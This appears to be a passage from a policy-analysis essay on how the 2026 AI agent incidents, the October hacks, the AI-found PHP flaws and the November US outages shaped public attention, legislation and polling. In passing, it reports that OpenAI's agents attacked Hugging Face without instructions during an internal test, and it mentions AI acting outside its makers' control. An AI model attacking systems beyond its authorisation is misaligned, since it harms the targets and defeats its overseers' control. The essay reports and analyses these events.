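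Critics of the companies had a stronger point about motives. Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and a warning that their product might end the world also suggests to investors that it is powerful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI and surveillance. The same report, ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), adds that the companies were helping to set the terms of their own regulation. This resembles the account of Khanal and colleagues, in which large technology companies define a problem and also supply the solution. It is a good reason to distrust the rules the companies prefer, but it does not make the attack less real, and a pause in training is expensive, which makes it less likely to be mere publicity.

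The most powerful opponents invoked China. President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China, and his adviser David Sacks blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia also opposed a broad slowdown but accepted the need for safeguards. At Hawley's hearing, senators disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. Chinese officials dismissed the American executives' warnings as scaremongering.

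On September 29 Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. He then put Jay Clayton in charge of a White House task force on superintelligence. Both steps let him respond to the alarm without giving a regulator new powers.

### Where matters stood by December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced their vote. The dispute over data centres is as much about electricity bills and land as about dangerous AI, so the result doesn't show how voters judged the Hugging Face attack. The win gave Democrats control of congressional committees from January, and Ted Lieu, the congressman behind the Kill Switch Act, became chair of the party's House caucus.

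His bill was still in committee in late November, and the FRONTIER Act was becoming less bipartisan. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was reworking the act to keep stricter state laws in force and to add rules on AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take subjects away from their committees. Five months is a short time compared with the seventeen months the oil-spill law took.

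More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of future AI incidents and advise Congress on a response. House Republicans also proposed a federal board to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. The board would have no power to regulate or punish anyone, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. But it would give the government its own account of the next attack, so Congress would not have to depend on the company responsible.

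By then the attack was competing with other news for attention. The roundup by Lau and colleagues begins with a scandal over Huang's relationship with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, and much of Congress's attention to AI had moved to chip exports. On November 18, after a week of computer outages, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds wrote to Clayton about AI-enabled cyber threats. They asked for better defensive tools and for security standards for agents, according to *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026). Cantwell's policy framework also covers loss of control, but in the letter the senators treated AI agents chiefly as a cybersecurity problem, for which Washington already had agencies and remedies.

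## The hacks and outages of autumn 2026: harm without an agreed cause

The computer failures that prompted the senators' letter disrupted far more lives than the Hugging Face attack had. In October 2026 hackers broke into an unusual number of companies and government agencies, and in mid-November a run of outages stopped flights, email and payments in the United States. This time the harm was easy to see, but people could not agree on how much AI had contributed to it.

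### The October hacks

Security specialists were calling October 2026 "Black October" before the month ended, according to The Tribune's *Cybersecurity a challenge in the AI age*. The largest loss came on October 29, when hackers stole about $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *What happened in Black October?* (Wilson, 2026) also lists data thefts from Denmark's population registry and the FBI, fake nuclear attack warnings on Ukraine's emergency apps, and an attack that defrosted supermarket freezers across Europe. Japan's government declared a cybersecurity state of emergency.

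The best count of the hacks comes from a Reuters survey of 16 security, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases, many between 30 and 100 percent, according to The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026). Sygnia, an Israeli firm, turned away as many victims on October 29 as it had from January to June. But Sophos and Huntress handled no more incidents than a year earlier, and Rapid7, whose total rose by 41 percent, saw no increase in severe ones. The firms used different baselines, and they have a reason to stress the danger because they sell help to victims. A victim whom one firm turned away may also have called several others and been counted more than once.

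The increase was probably real, because an insurance broker saw it too. Marsh's clients reported 105 cyber incidents in the last two weeks of October, compared with 48 in the last two weeks of May, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026).

It is harder to tell how much of the increase was due to AI, since the survey counted break-ins and not the tools behind them. Specialists told Reuters that freely available agents had made hackers much more effective. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike said the difference was AI's ability to work fast and keep trying, not new kinds of attack. If he is right, AI mostly added to the number of familiar crimes, and an investigator may find little to distinguish one of these break-ins from an older one. Many people blame the Binance theft on TraderTraitor, a North Korean group that the FBI held responsible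 for stealing about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The group could therefore already carry out very large thefts before the agents of 2026 existed.

### The PHP emergency

AI's role was much clearer in the October 21 emergency over PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70 percent of websites. Researchers had found two flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without logging in. According to The Indian Express' *What is PHP2Shell* (2026), the security company Wiz said it had found them with AI tools, and OpenAI said another firm, Calif, had found one using an OpenAI model.

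The volunteers who maintain PHP announced the problem on October 20 and released patches the next day. In between, many organisations switched off their websites as a precaution, including Japan's Finance Ministry, the Port of Rotterdam and the foundation that runs Wikipedia. The public therefore mostly noticed the response to the danger that day.

It is less certain that any attack succeeded. Amazon's decoy servers recorded an attempt to use the flaws on October 17, three days before the announcement (Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force*, 2026). The head of the internet company Cloudflare said it saw millions of attempts once the flaws were public (ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*). But a researcher at the security firm watchTowr said that nobody had yet succeeded (Greig's *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*,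 2026).

On October 26 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) listed the PHP flaws as actively exploited and gave federal agencies three days to install the patches. *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* (Greig, 2026) explains that CISA's definition of exploitation includes failed attempts, so the listing did not confirm that any attack had succeeded. Two security companies, Sophos and Palo Alto Networks, had claimed to see successful attacks and then withdrawn the claims. The Tribune's suggestion that the flaws were behind the whole month's hacking therefore goes well beyond the evidence, and much of that hacking happened before the flaws were public.

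The flaws were in PHP before AI found them, so whether AI made the world more dangerous or safer that week depends on who would otherwise have found them, and when. AI also gave website owners less time to respond, because attackers could use it to study a patch and write a working attack within an hour. About a week later, 32.5 million PHP services still reported versions with the flaws, roughly three-quarters of those that reported a version, though some may have been repaired without a change in version number.

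### The November outages

The outages began on Thursday, November 12, when Microsoft's email and messaging services failed for about a day. The table shows how organisations and officials explained the main failures, and the evidence for the theory that rushed fixes for flaws found by AI had caused them.

| Outage | Stated cause | Evidence for a hurried repair of an AI-found flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, November 12 | A bug dating from July, rerouted traffic and reduced server capacity | No direct evidence, and Microsoft denied that AI was involved |
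| Air traffic control, November 13 | A new router that flooded the network with messages | No direct evidence, and the work was part of a planned upgrade |
| Workday, payroll software, November 13–14 | A test of its backup site | No direct evidence |
| JPMorgan Chase, November 16 | A software bug | Anonymous sources |
| United Airlines, November 16 | A technology failure | No direct evidence |
| Apple, November 17 | An internal update | No direct evidence |
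| National Security Agency (NSA), November 17 | Routine maintenance | A public statement by the director of national intelligence |

The air traffic failure did the most harm. At about 3:30 p.m. on November 13, radar and communications became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres that direct planes at high altitude. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures nationwide, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., as Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air, and all landed safely. Reuters' *US could face more serious aviation outages without immediate action, official says* (2026) reports more than 18,000 cancelled flights and 1.5 million affected passengers.

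FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the agency's preliminary findings on December 1. A technician from the contractor L3Harris had failed to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on October 21 and tried again on November 13. He did not know that a fault in the fibre-optic line was keeping the router from configuring itself. He "ultimately forced it through", and the router set off a flood of signals through a backup copper line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*.

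L3Harris had published a different explanation the evening before. It blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, made worse by a recent switch from copper to fibre, and asked the manufacturer to change the software. Both accounts could be true, since a bad line and a clumsy installation could have exposed a weakness in the equipment. But they differ on who was responsible, which matters to L3Harris because the FAA pays it roughly $1 billion to maintain the network.

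### An attack, old faults or rushed repairs

After a month of hacks, many people suspected another attack. According to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026), social media posts had predicted a global cyberattack on November 17 that would empty bank accounts, and users connected the prediction to problems at Apple and the NSA that day. Senator Josh Hawley said that if the failures were a coincidence, it was "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world".

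Officials and companies denied an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said there was "zero evidence" of one, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said he was 98 percent certain there hadn't been one. But officials have reasons to calm the public, and both men spoke within days, before the FAA had explained its own failure. The later technical explanations from Microsoft, Workday and the FAA are better evidence. Each described a chain of faults that could have happened without an attacker. JPMorgan, Apple and United published much less that the public could check.

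The coincidence was also smaller than it looked. Once reporters were watching for outages, they counted ones that would normally have got little attention. United's failure delayed about 150 flights, and Protos' *A bad week for critical infrastructure* (2026) included an hour-long disruption to the National Weather Service's website. Large computer systems fail often enough that anyone looking could probably find several failures in most weeks, though not a nationwide halt to flights.

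The third explanation came from the *Washington Sun*, which reported on November 18 that Wall Street executives and the NSA had told members of Congress that attempts to fix flaws found by AI had caused the week's outages. The report relied on three sources, according to Slashdot's *Bank CEOs, NSA Tell Congress That AI-Driven Patches Are Behind Outages* (2026). A congressional official told the newspaper that organisations were installing "more than the system was designed for". Other outlets repeated the claim with more confidence than the evidence supported. The boldest headline was Tangermann's *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (2026), although his article was more careful. Forlini's *'A failure of implementation'* (2026) limited the claim to some of the outages.

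Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress* (2026), a fact-check from a little-known site, rated two of the claims it examined unproven and one misleading, because the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA had given other explanations. That reasoning is fair for the FAA, whose contractor had already finished more than 70 percent of the move from copper to fibre, but less so for the NSA. Installing patches is a normal part of "routine maintenance", so the agency's explanation is compatible with the newspaper's. Jay Clayton, then director of national intelligence, had also said in a television interview on November 17 that patches for an AI-found PHP flaw caused the NSA outage. His statement is the best evidence for the theory, though it did not come from a published investigation.

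Microsoft's case shows how easily the theory can be stretched. IBTimes UK's *Is AI Making the Internet Less Safe?* describes the defect as part of a fix that the company had begun to install over the summer. That was a repair that went wrong, but the repair began months before the PHP emergency, and companies repair software for many reasons. Clayton's broader version is that everybody was upgrading old systems at once and some did not come back as expected. This may well be true, but it would also cover the FAA's router, which had nothing to do with AI.

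### Stone's causal stories

In the 1989 article *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas*, the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a bad situation becomes a political problem when people tell a convincing story about its cause. She sorted these stories by whether someone acted on purpose and whether they intended the result. In a story of accident, nobody did either, while in a story of intent, someone meant to do harm. A third kind, which includes negligence, covers deliberate actions that cause unintended harm. The fourth covers harm that someone brings about through machines or people following orders. People who want change try to replace a story of accident with one of intent or negligence, so that the public has someone to hold responsible.

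President Trump mostly described the failures as accidents. "Things like that happen. It's fine," he said of the outages, and he described the air traffic failure as old equipment having a heart attack. L3Harris also called its part an accident, stressing that years of testing had not caught the router problem. Rubio's claim that the failures were unrelated supported this account, since unrelated accidents do not need a common remedy.

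Those who blamed negligence disagreed about who had been negligent. Trump also blamed the previous administration, according to Gulf News' *First emails, then flights and banks*. The transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed L3Harris. At a Senate hearing on December 2, the Democrat Tammy Duckworth blamed Duffy, arguing that a government that hires a contractor has to check its work. Duffy conceded that "there should have been far better oversight" (Attack of the Fanboy's *What caused the Nov. 13 FAA nationwide ground stop?*). The travel editor Peter Greenberg blamed chronic underfunding of the FAA going back fifty years. Liz Fong-Jones, a labour organiser who has worked on software reliability for two decades, said that job cuts had reduced safety margins, though there was no evidence that they had caused these outages.

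Hawley's remark about coincidence hinted at intent, without naming anyone. The October hacks fit that story much better, because thieves obviously meant to steal.

In the story about rushed repairs, no one is clearly to blame. Researchers used AI to find a flaw, maintainers published a patch, and technicians installed it quickly because hackers were doing the same research. Each group behaved fairly sensibly, but an old system then failed. Stone called explanations of this kind complex causes, and thought that in politics they often work like accidents because no one person or organisation controls the whole chain.

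People who want stricter rules for AI could still argue that AI companies were negligent in releasing powerful tools before hospitals and banks were ready. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for such rules, did not go that far when he spoke to the *Washington Sun*. He found it somewhat reassuring that nobody had attacked, and pointed to how much critical infrastructure depends on old software full of flaws. That is a good reason to replace the software, but it gives legislators little reason to regulate AI developers.

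Others connected the outages to loss of control. *AI keeps crossing lines*, an opinion piece in andmagazine, set them beside the Hugging Face attack and asked what would happen when no government was behind the next outage. No public evidence showed that an AI agent had caused any of the November failures, so the comparison is only a warning about the future. Stone's category of accidents also includes machines that run amok, so even after a real agent attack, advocates would have to show that the developer had been careless.

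### What Congress took up

The first hearings after the outages were about air traffic control. A House subcommittee questioned Bedford on December 1, and a subcommittee of the Senate Commerce Committee questioned Duffy the next day. The Senate hearing's title, *Preventing the Next Ground Stop: Modernizing America's Air Traffic Control System*, presupposed that old equipment was the problem.

Duffy had already been asking for $30 billion to modernise the system, and on the evening of the ground stop he raised the figure to $50 billion. Trump said the "silver lining" was that Congress now seemed receptive to the request, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026). This closely matches Kingdon's description of a policy window, but members of Congress were less receptive than Trump expected. They had given the FAA $12.5 billion the year before, and it had committed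 about $4.5 billion of that. The new request was two pages long, and someone at the House hearing called it "whiplash-inducing".

The FAA had learned some lessons without new money. It stopped installing the new routers and switched off a suspect function on about 60 already in place, according to Hindustan Times' *Behind the week of US tech outages*. Duffy promised that the agency would monitor the network with outside tools rather than rely on the contractor alone (CBS News' *Problems at FAA run far deeper than what was blamed*). All thirteen Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee demanded answers about the cause, and Senator Jack Reed called for an independent investigation of the ground stop.

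AI came up more directly in a hearing about hacking. In late November an intruder got into systems at the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, which tracks money laundering, and the CIA and the FBI also suffered breaches. At a House Financial Services Committee hearing the following week, members asked four regulators whether their databases were safe from AI-powered attacks. Maxine Waters, the committee's senior Democrat, blamed the breach partly on the administration's removal of safeguards (FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate*). The regulators talked about audits, new security officers and patching, and nobody in the exchange needed to decide whether AI itself required new rules.

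### How an unclear cause affects attention

The unclear cause of the November outages probably increased attention to them for a few days, as contradictory statements had at Three Mile Island. Both parties demanded briefings because nobody had explained what was happening. But a demand for information does not favour any particular policy, and it weakens once someone offers a plausible explanation.

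People also disputed the cause of the *Exxon Valdez* spill in 1989 and who was to blame, but everybody recognised it as an oil spill. In November 2026 people disagreed about the cause and also about whether there was one event or seven, and whether any of them concerned AI. For advocates of AI regulation, that is a more serious obstacle than a dispute over blame. The ground stop, like the Tempe crash, clearly belonged to another field. Aviation policy already had its own committees, an agency and an unfinished modernisation programme.

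The debate also followed the pattern Birkland proposed in 2019. In the first week people discussed foreign attackers, layoffs, AI, old machines and rushed repairs. By early December, the public argument about the ground stop had narrowed to a router, a contractor and a sum of money, partly for the good reason that investigators had learned more. The other outages received less public investigation, so their causes remained less certain.

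### Whether AI had now had a disaster

These events make it harder to say that AI risk has had no disaster. The October hacks did real damage, and AI probably contributed to their number, so they count as evidence about misuse. But the damage was far from catastrophic, and nobody has worked out how much of it would have happened without AI. The PHP emergency has the firmest link to AI, but much of its visible disruption came from precautions. The NSA's outage is the only one in November that an official has tied, on the record, to a flaw found by AI, and the agency said its most important work had continued.

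None of these events is known to have involved an AI system escaping human control. The Hugging Face attack remains better evidence of that danger, although it did far less harm. By December 2026, AI had probably contributed to serious harm and had separately shown signs of acting outside its makers' control, but no single event had combined the two in a way the public could recognise.

That judgment could change without another attack. An inquiry could trace which of October's break-ins had depended on AI. It might turn the hacks into one story, as the Dutch inquiry did with the benefits cases, or find that most of them would have happened anyway.

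## What surveys and experiments show about attention and belief

American pollsters asked about AI many times in 2026, so we can check whether the agent incidents and the computer outages changed public opinion. We separate concern, which is how worried people say they are when asked about a subject, from salience, which is how prominent the subject is in their minds. Pollsters measure salience by asking people to name problems without a prompt, or to say what decided their vote.

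People can easily say they are concerned about dozens of problems, but they can't keep them all in mind, and each person has only one vote. Someone who tells a pollster that AI might threaten humanity may not think about it again until the next survey.

Birkland's theory is about agendas, so a focusing event should first raise an issue's salience. Millions of people already believed that oil kills seabirds, and the *Exxon Valdez* spill made them think about it in the same month. An event can also change beliefs by teaching people something new, but the theory does not depend on this. Steady survey answers about how dangerous AI is would therefore not prove that the incidents of 2026 failed to focus attention.

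### The polls of September and October

On September 18, ten days after Jacob Coxon's resignation post, CBS News published a poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which found that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people and wanted to slow development but not stop it. Reuters and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults online over the four days to September 20, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on September 30. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) describes an October poll by ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos.

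| Poll | Who answered | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, to September 20 | Adults | AI's effect on society | 39% negative, 11% positive |
| Reuters/Ipsos, to September 20 | Adults | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| Quinnipiac, September 30 | Adults | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat |
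| AP-NORC, October | Adults | Speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 21 | Adults | Whether AI is good or bad for society | 57% bad, 42% good |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Registered voters | Whether AI could get out of control and risk humanity's future | 62% agreed |

These two polls can't show whether hostility to AI rose or fell, because their questions were worded differently. Ipsos worked on both the September poll in which 39 percent saw a negative effect and the October poll in which 57 percent called AI bad for society. The negative share was 18 points higher in October, but half the people in the September poll were unsure or gave no answer, while nearly everyone in October picked a side. Among those who picked a side, the negative share was 78 percent in September and 58 percent in October. To measure a change, the same pollster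 has to put the same question to the same kind of sample.

Fear of AI acting on its own also looks weaker when people have to compare it with another fear. Most people in the CBS poll worried about it. But when Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous agents doing so, 52 percent chose humans and 33 percent chose agents. The Quinnipiac poll followed a summer in which agents had attacked a company without instructions. The incidents did not make loss of control most people's main fear about AI, though the share who put it first may have been even smaller before.

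Support for regulation was very high. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent opposed it. When respondents were offered four options for the pace of development, 47 percent wanted to slow down and another 30 percent wanted to stop work on powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten people said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about as many said this about protecting workers, and most also gave high importance to the environment and economic growth. Because people can call everything on a list important, such answers are a poor measure of salience.

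### Belief in the danger barely moved

The October Reuters/Ipsos result of 62 percent was about the same as in August 2025. In the fourteen months between the polls, Anthropic reported the AI-run espionage campaign, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Coxon's warning reached a very large audience. If these events had convinced many people that AI could escape control, the figure should have risen.

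Other repeated questions also showed little change. Quinnipiac found that 53 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and called this little changed from its poll of March 30. The share of people in the Reuters/Ipsos polls who saw a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September, the highest since the question began in March. A three-point rise could easily be chance. For shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in two random samples of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, the 95 percent margin of error on the change is

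1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

If the August sample was as large as September's, that comes to about 3.8 points.

Other polls, however, suggest that concern has risen. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) is based on a YouGov poll from September 18 to 21. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* reports that more people than in past years think AI does more harm than good. YouGov's interviews took place less than two weeks after Coxon's post, when the news was full of warnings. Concern may have jumped in September and dropped back by October, which a comparison between August 2025 and October 2026 would miss. That would fit what we know about attention to disasters, but it would not be a lasting change in belief.

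### Why it might not have moved

One explanation is that most people who were open to the idea had accepted it years earlier. In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, a Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 61 percent of Americans thought AI could threaten the future of humanity. Pew Research Center has asked a milder question over a longer period. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent in June 2026, according to WOWO's *More Americans Fear Technology Could Take Their Jobs, Gallup Finds* and Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*. Nearly all of that rise came in the months after ChatGPT's launch. Pew found 38 percent in December 2022, two weeks after the launch, and 52 percent the following summer. Concern then stayed level for about three years.

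Chapman University's survey of fears, conducted in spring 2026, also shows that people were worried about AI before the summer. Just over half of about 1,200 respondents feared that AI would harm the political process, and nearly half that it would hurt the economy. Chapman had not asked about AI in earlier years, so the survey can't show whether these fears have grown, although Popular Science's *For the first time, artificial intelligence is a top 10 fear* makes it sound as if they have. The survey also found that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) notes that the data can't show whether using AI reduces fear or less fearful people use it more.

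High concern is only a partial explanation, because a figure of 62 percent leaves 38 percent who could still change their minds, though they may be the hardest to persuade. Concern could also have intensified without spreading, if somewhat worried people became very worried. The share of people who are very concerned about human survival, which Quinnipiac put at 38 percent, would therefore be worth tracking.

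The samples may also differ. The October figure covers registered voters, who tend to be older than other adults. If the August 2025 figure covers all adults, that difference could hide a change of a few points, though probably not a large one.

Opposite changes among Democrats and Republicans could also have cancelled out. In YouGov's September poll, 53 percent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 percent of Republicans. President Trump was calling the warnings a hoax at the time. If Democrats became more worried while some Republicans followed the president and became less worried, the total would hardly change. Testing this would require figures by party from before the summer, since the gap may be older than the incidents.

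The incidents may instead have changed what people wanted the government to do. Someone who already thought AI was dangerous could have learned from the Hugging Face attack that companies were not containing it, and started to support stricter rules. This is consistent with the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, in which 73 percent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. But the incidents did not create the demand for caution. In a July 2023 poll that YouGov ran for the AI Policy Institute, a group that campaigns for regulation, 72 percent of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up. The wording of that poll differs too much from the 2026 polls to measure a trend.

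I think the most likely explanation is that concern was already high, because that also explains why Pew's series stayed flat for so long before the incidents.

Polls can detect changes in opinion about technology. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27 percent of workers worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. Among college graduates, the share had already risen from 8 percent in 2021 to 20 percent in 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. People can see new tools arriving at their own workplaces, and their worry grew without a disaster.

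### Salience before the outages

The best-known measure of salience in the United States is a question Gallup has asked for decades: "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Interviewers do not offer a list of answers, so people name AI only if it comes to mind.

Answers to this question can change quickly. *Government, immigration top Americans’ concerns* (2026) reports that 19 percent named immigration in December 2025, 10 percent in January 2026 and 20 percent in February. Few people can have changed their basic views on immigration twice in two months. The other leading answers in February were the government at 29 percent, the economy in general at 11 percent and inflation at 8 percent. None of these four was about AI, and a new problem has to compete with them. The share naming an economic problem of any kind later rose from 28 percent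 in July to 38 percent in August, then fell to 31 percent in September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*.

Gallup's survey dates are well suited to testing the effect of the summer's incidents. The July survey ended on July 19, two days before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The September survey began a week before Coxon's post, so October's is the first conducted entirely after it. A clear rise from July to October in the share of respondents naming AI would be better evidence of a focusing event than answers to any of the direct questions about danger.

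Polls from around the November elections suggest that AI still had limited salience for voters. Shortly before the vote, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) summarised polls as showing that voters were wary of AI but did not yet rank it high among the issues that would decide their votes. Afterwards, a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll asked voters for the most important factor in their choice. Inflation and the cost of living came first with 23 percent, followed by democracy and jobs with 10 percent each (Stagwell, *November Harvard Caps / Harris Poll*, 2026). Only 4 percent chose the conflict with Iran, even though the United States was directly involved, so an important subject can still decide few votes.

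These results seem to contradict the exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had heavily influenced them, but those answers are closer to a measure of concern than of what decided their votes. The exit poll asked about AI directly, and someone who dislikes data centres can easily agree that they influenced a vote that was mostly about prices. It also combined AI with data centres, which about two-thirds of Americans opposed in the ABC poll.

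### After the November outages

Millions of people had experienced the outages when YouGov surveyed 1,623 citizens from November 20 to 23. YouGov's *Two-thirds of Americans think major tech outages have happened more often* (2026) reports that 65 percent were worried about major cyberattacks on American computer systems, including 27 percent who were very worried.

Many people also believed that an attack had already happened. In a survey of 1,050 likely voters on November 18, 19 and 22, described in Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles*, 46 percent thought the failures were part of a coordinated cyberattack, 28 percent thought they were a coincidence and 26 percent were unsure. According to Al-Aqidi's *America's Outages Expose A Crisis Of Trust* (2026), officials including the FBI's deputy director had told a congressional hearing on the first day of the survey that they had no evidence of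 an attack. The survey did not offer the theory that hurried repairs of AI-found flaws had caused some of the failures. People who suspected a common cause like this had no good answer to choose, so the 46 percent figure may overstate belief in an attack.

The Harvard CAPS/Harris poll, an online survey of 2,150 registered voters from November 20 to 23, comes closest to showing an effect on salience. The share naming cybersecurity as a top national issue rose four points from October, though inflation and the economy still ranked first. If both polls were random samples of that size, a change of more than about three points would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. Online panels are not quite random samples, and the October hacks may have contributed to the rise. Still, it is roughly what Birkland's theory predicts after a harmful event that everyone hears about.

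The attention went to cybersecurity, and Stagwell's summary of the results does not mention AI. Voters seem to have classified the outages in much the same way as the senators who wrote to the White House about them.

### An experiment with state legislators

Everyone lives through the same news, so polls can't isolate the effect of an event. Experiments can, because researchers randomly assign who receives which message. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, published in 2023, tested what gets legislators to pay attention to AI policy. The researchers worked with an AI think tank that emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, nearly one for every state legislator in the country.

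Some emails told a story about AI and others gave expert information. A control group received background on the think tank instead. The emails also presented AI policy as a matter of either technological competition or ethics. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked links to further material, and whether anyone registered for or attended a webinar.

Compared with the control email, expert information increased engagement by 28 percent and stories increased it by 34 percent. The researchers concluded that the two were equally effective. These are relative increases, so if 50 of every 1,000 control offices had responded, the figures would be 64 for expert information and 67 for stories. The ethical and competitive framings worked equally well. Offices responded more in states with less previous experience of AI policy and in more professional legislatures, where an aide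 may have clicked rather than the legislator.

The experiment suggests that officials can notice a problem without the kind of push that Kingdon described, such as a crisis. A well-chosen email from specialists was enough to interest some offices in a technical subject, and a vivid story added little or nothing. This is consistent with California and New York having legislated on catastrophic AI risk without a disaster to prompt them.

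But opening a link is a very small commitment. It carries no risk for legislators and doesn't put AI on a committee's agenda. The emails also reached each office separately. After an oil spill, legislators know that voters, reporters and their colleagues are all watching the same thing, which makes it politically risky to do nothing. An email can't create that pressure, however good its story is. The experiment is therefore good evidence that experts can get legislators' attention without a disaster, but weak evidence about what it takes to pass a law.

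### An experiment with news headlines

In three survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi had 10,800 participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but did not make them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. Whichever headlines they read, participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks. These results count against the complaint that talk of extinction distracts the public from present problems, at least as far as people's stated concerns go.

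These headlines were warnings, not reports of an incident like the Hugging Face attack, so the experiments do not directly measure how people react when an AI system does something alarming. But they show that news can change belief in the danger, which makes the steady polls of 2025 and 2026 more puzzling. The effect of a headline may wear off within days, and it may have been smaller by 2026, when most people had already heard many such warnings. Outside an experiment, people also hear politicians and executives dismiss these warnings.

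## How attention would behave after a serious AI accident

Several prominent people in AI soon expect an accident much worse than anything that happened in 2026, and some of them think it would finally make governments act. No such accident has happened, so estimates of its effects have to rely on expert judgement and on what followed other disasters.

### What Hinton and the companies predict

The Guardian published an interview with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton on November 3, 2026, according to Khaama Press' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Major AI Crisis by 2027*. Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI”* reports that Hinton compared the summer's agent incidents to the accident at Three Mile Island. He said worse would follow: "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl". He used "Chernobyl" to mean an AI attack that causes a huge power cut or, in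 the version in 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót* (2026), a hack that brings down the global payment system for a week. NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* adds that he thought such an event would make "world leaders other than Trump" take notice, and that people could recover from it.

Hinton's prediction is an expert judgement, and its date deserves less weight than its general warning. He knows neural networks as well as anyone, but the timing of an attack depends on what hackers try and how well banks and power companies defend themselves. He has also misjudged timing before. In 2016 he said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years.

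The comparison with nuclear power also gives less reason for hope than Hinton seems to think. Chernobyl led to two treaties quickly, but a treaty on reactor safety took eight years. Three Mile Island did not make Chernobyl more likely, since the two reactors had little in common. An AI accident would be a stronger reason to expect a worse one, because companies keep building more capable versions of the same kind of system.

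Hinton wants an independent AI regulator, similar to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), that would make companies show that a model does more good than harm before releasing it. The Russian technology site CNews reports that he cited thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold as safe in more than 40 countries and that caused severe birth defects. The US response is a good precedent. The United States had few victims because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve the drug, but Congress still passed a strict law in October 1962 that made companies prove a drug works before selling it. Senator Estes Kefauver had a stalled drug bill ready, although he had aimed it mainly at high prices.

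A regulator that looked only at releases would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which began in an internal test. But the 1962 law also made companies notify the FDA before they tried a drug on people, and AI would need an equivalent rule.

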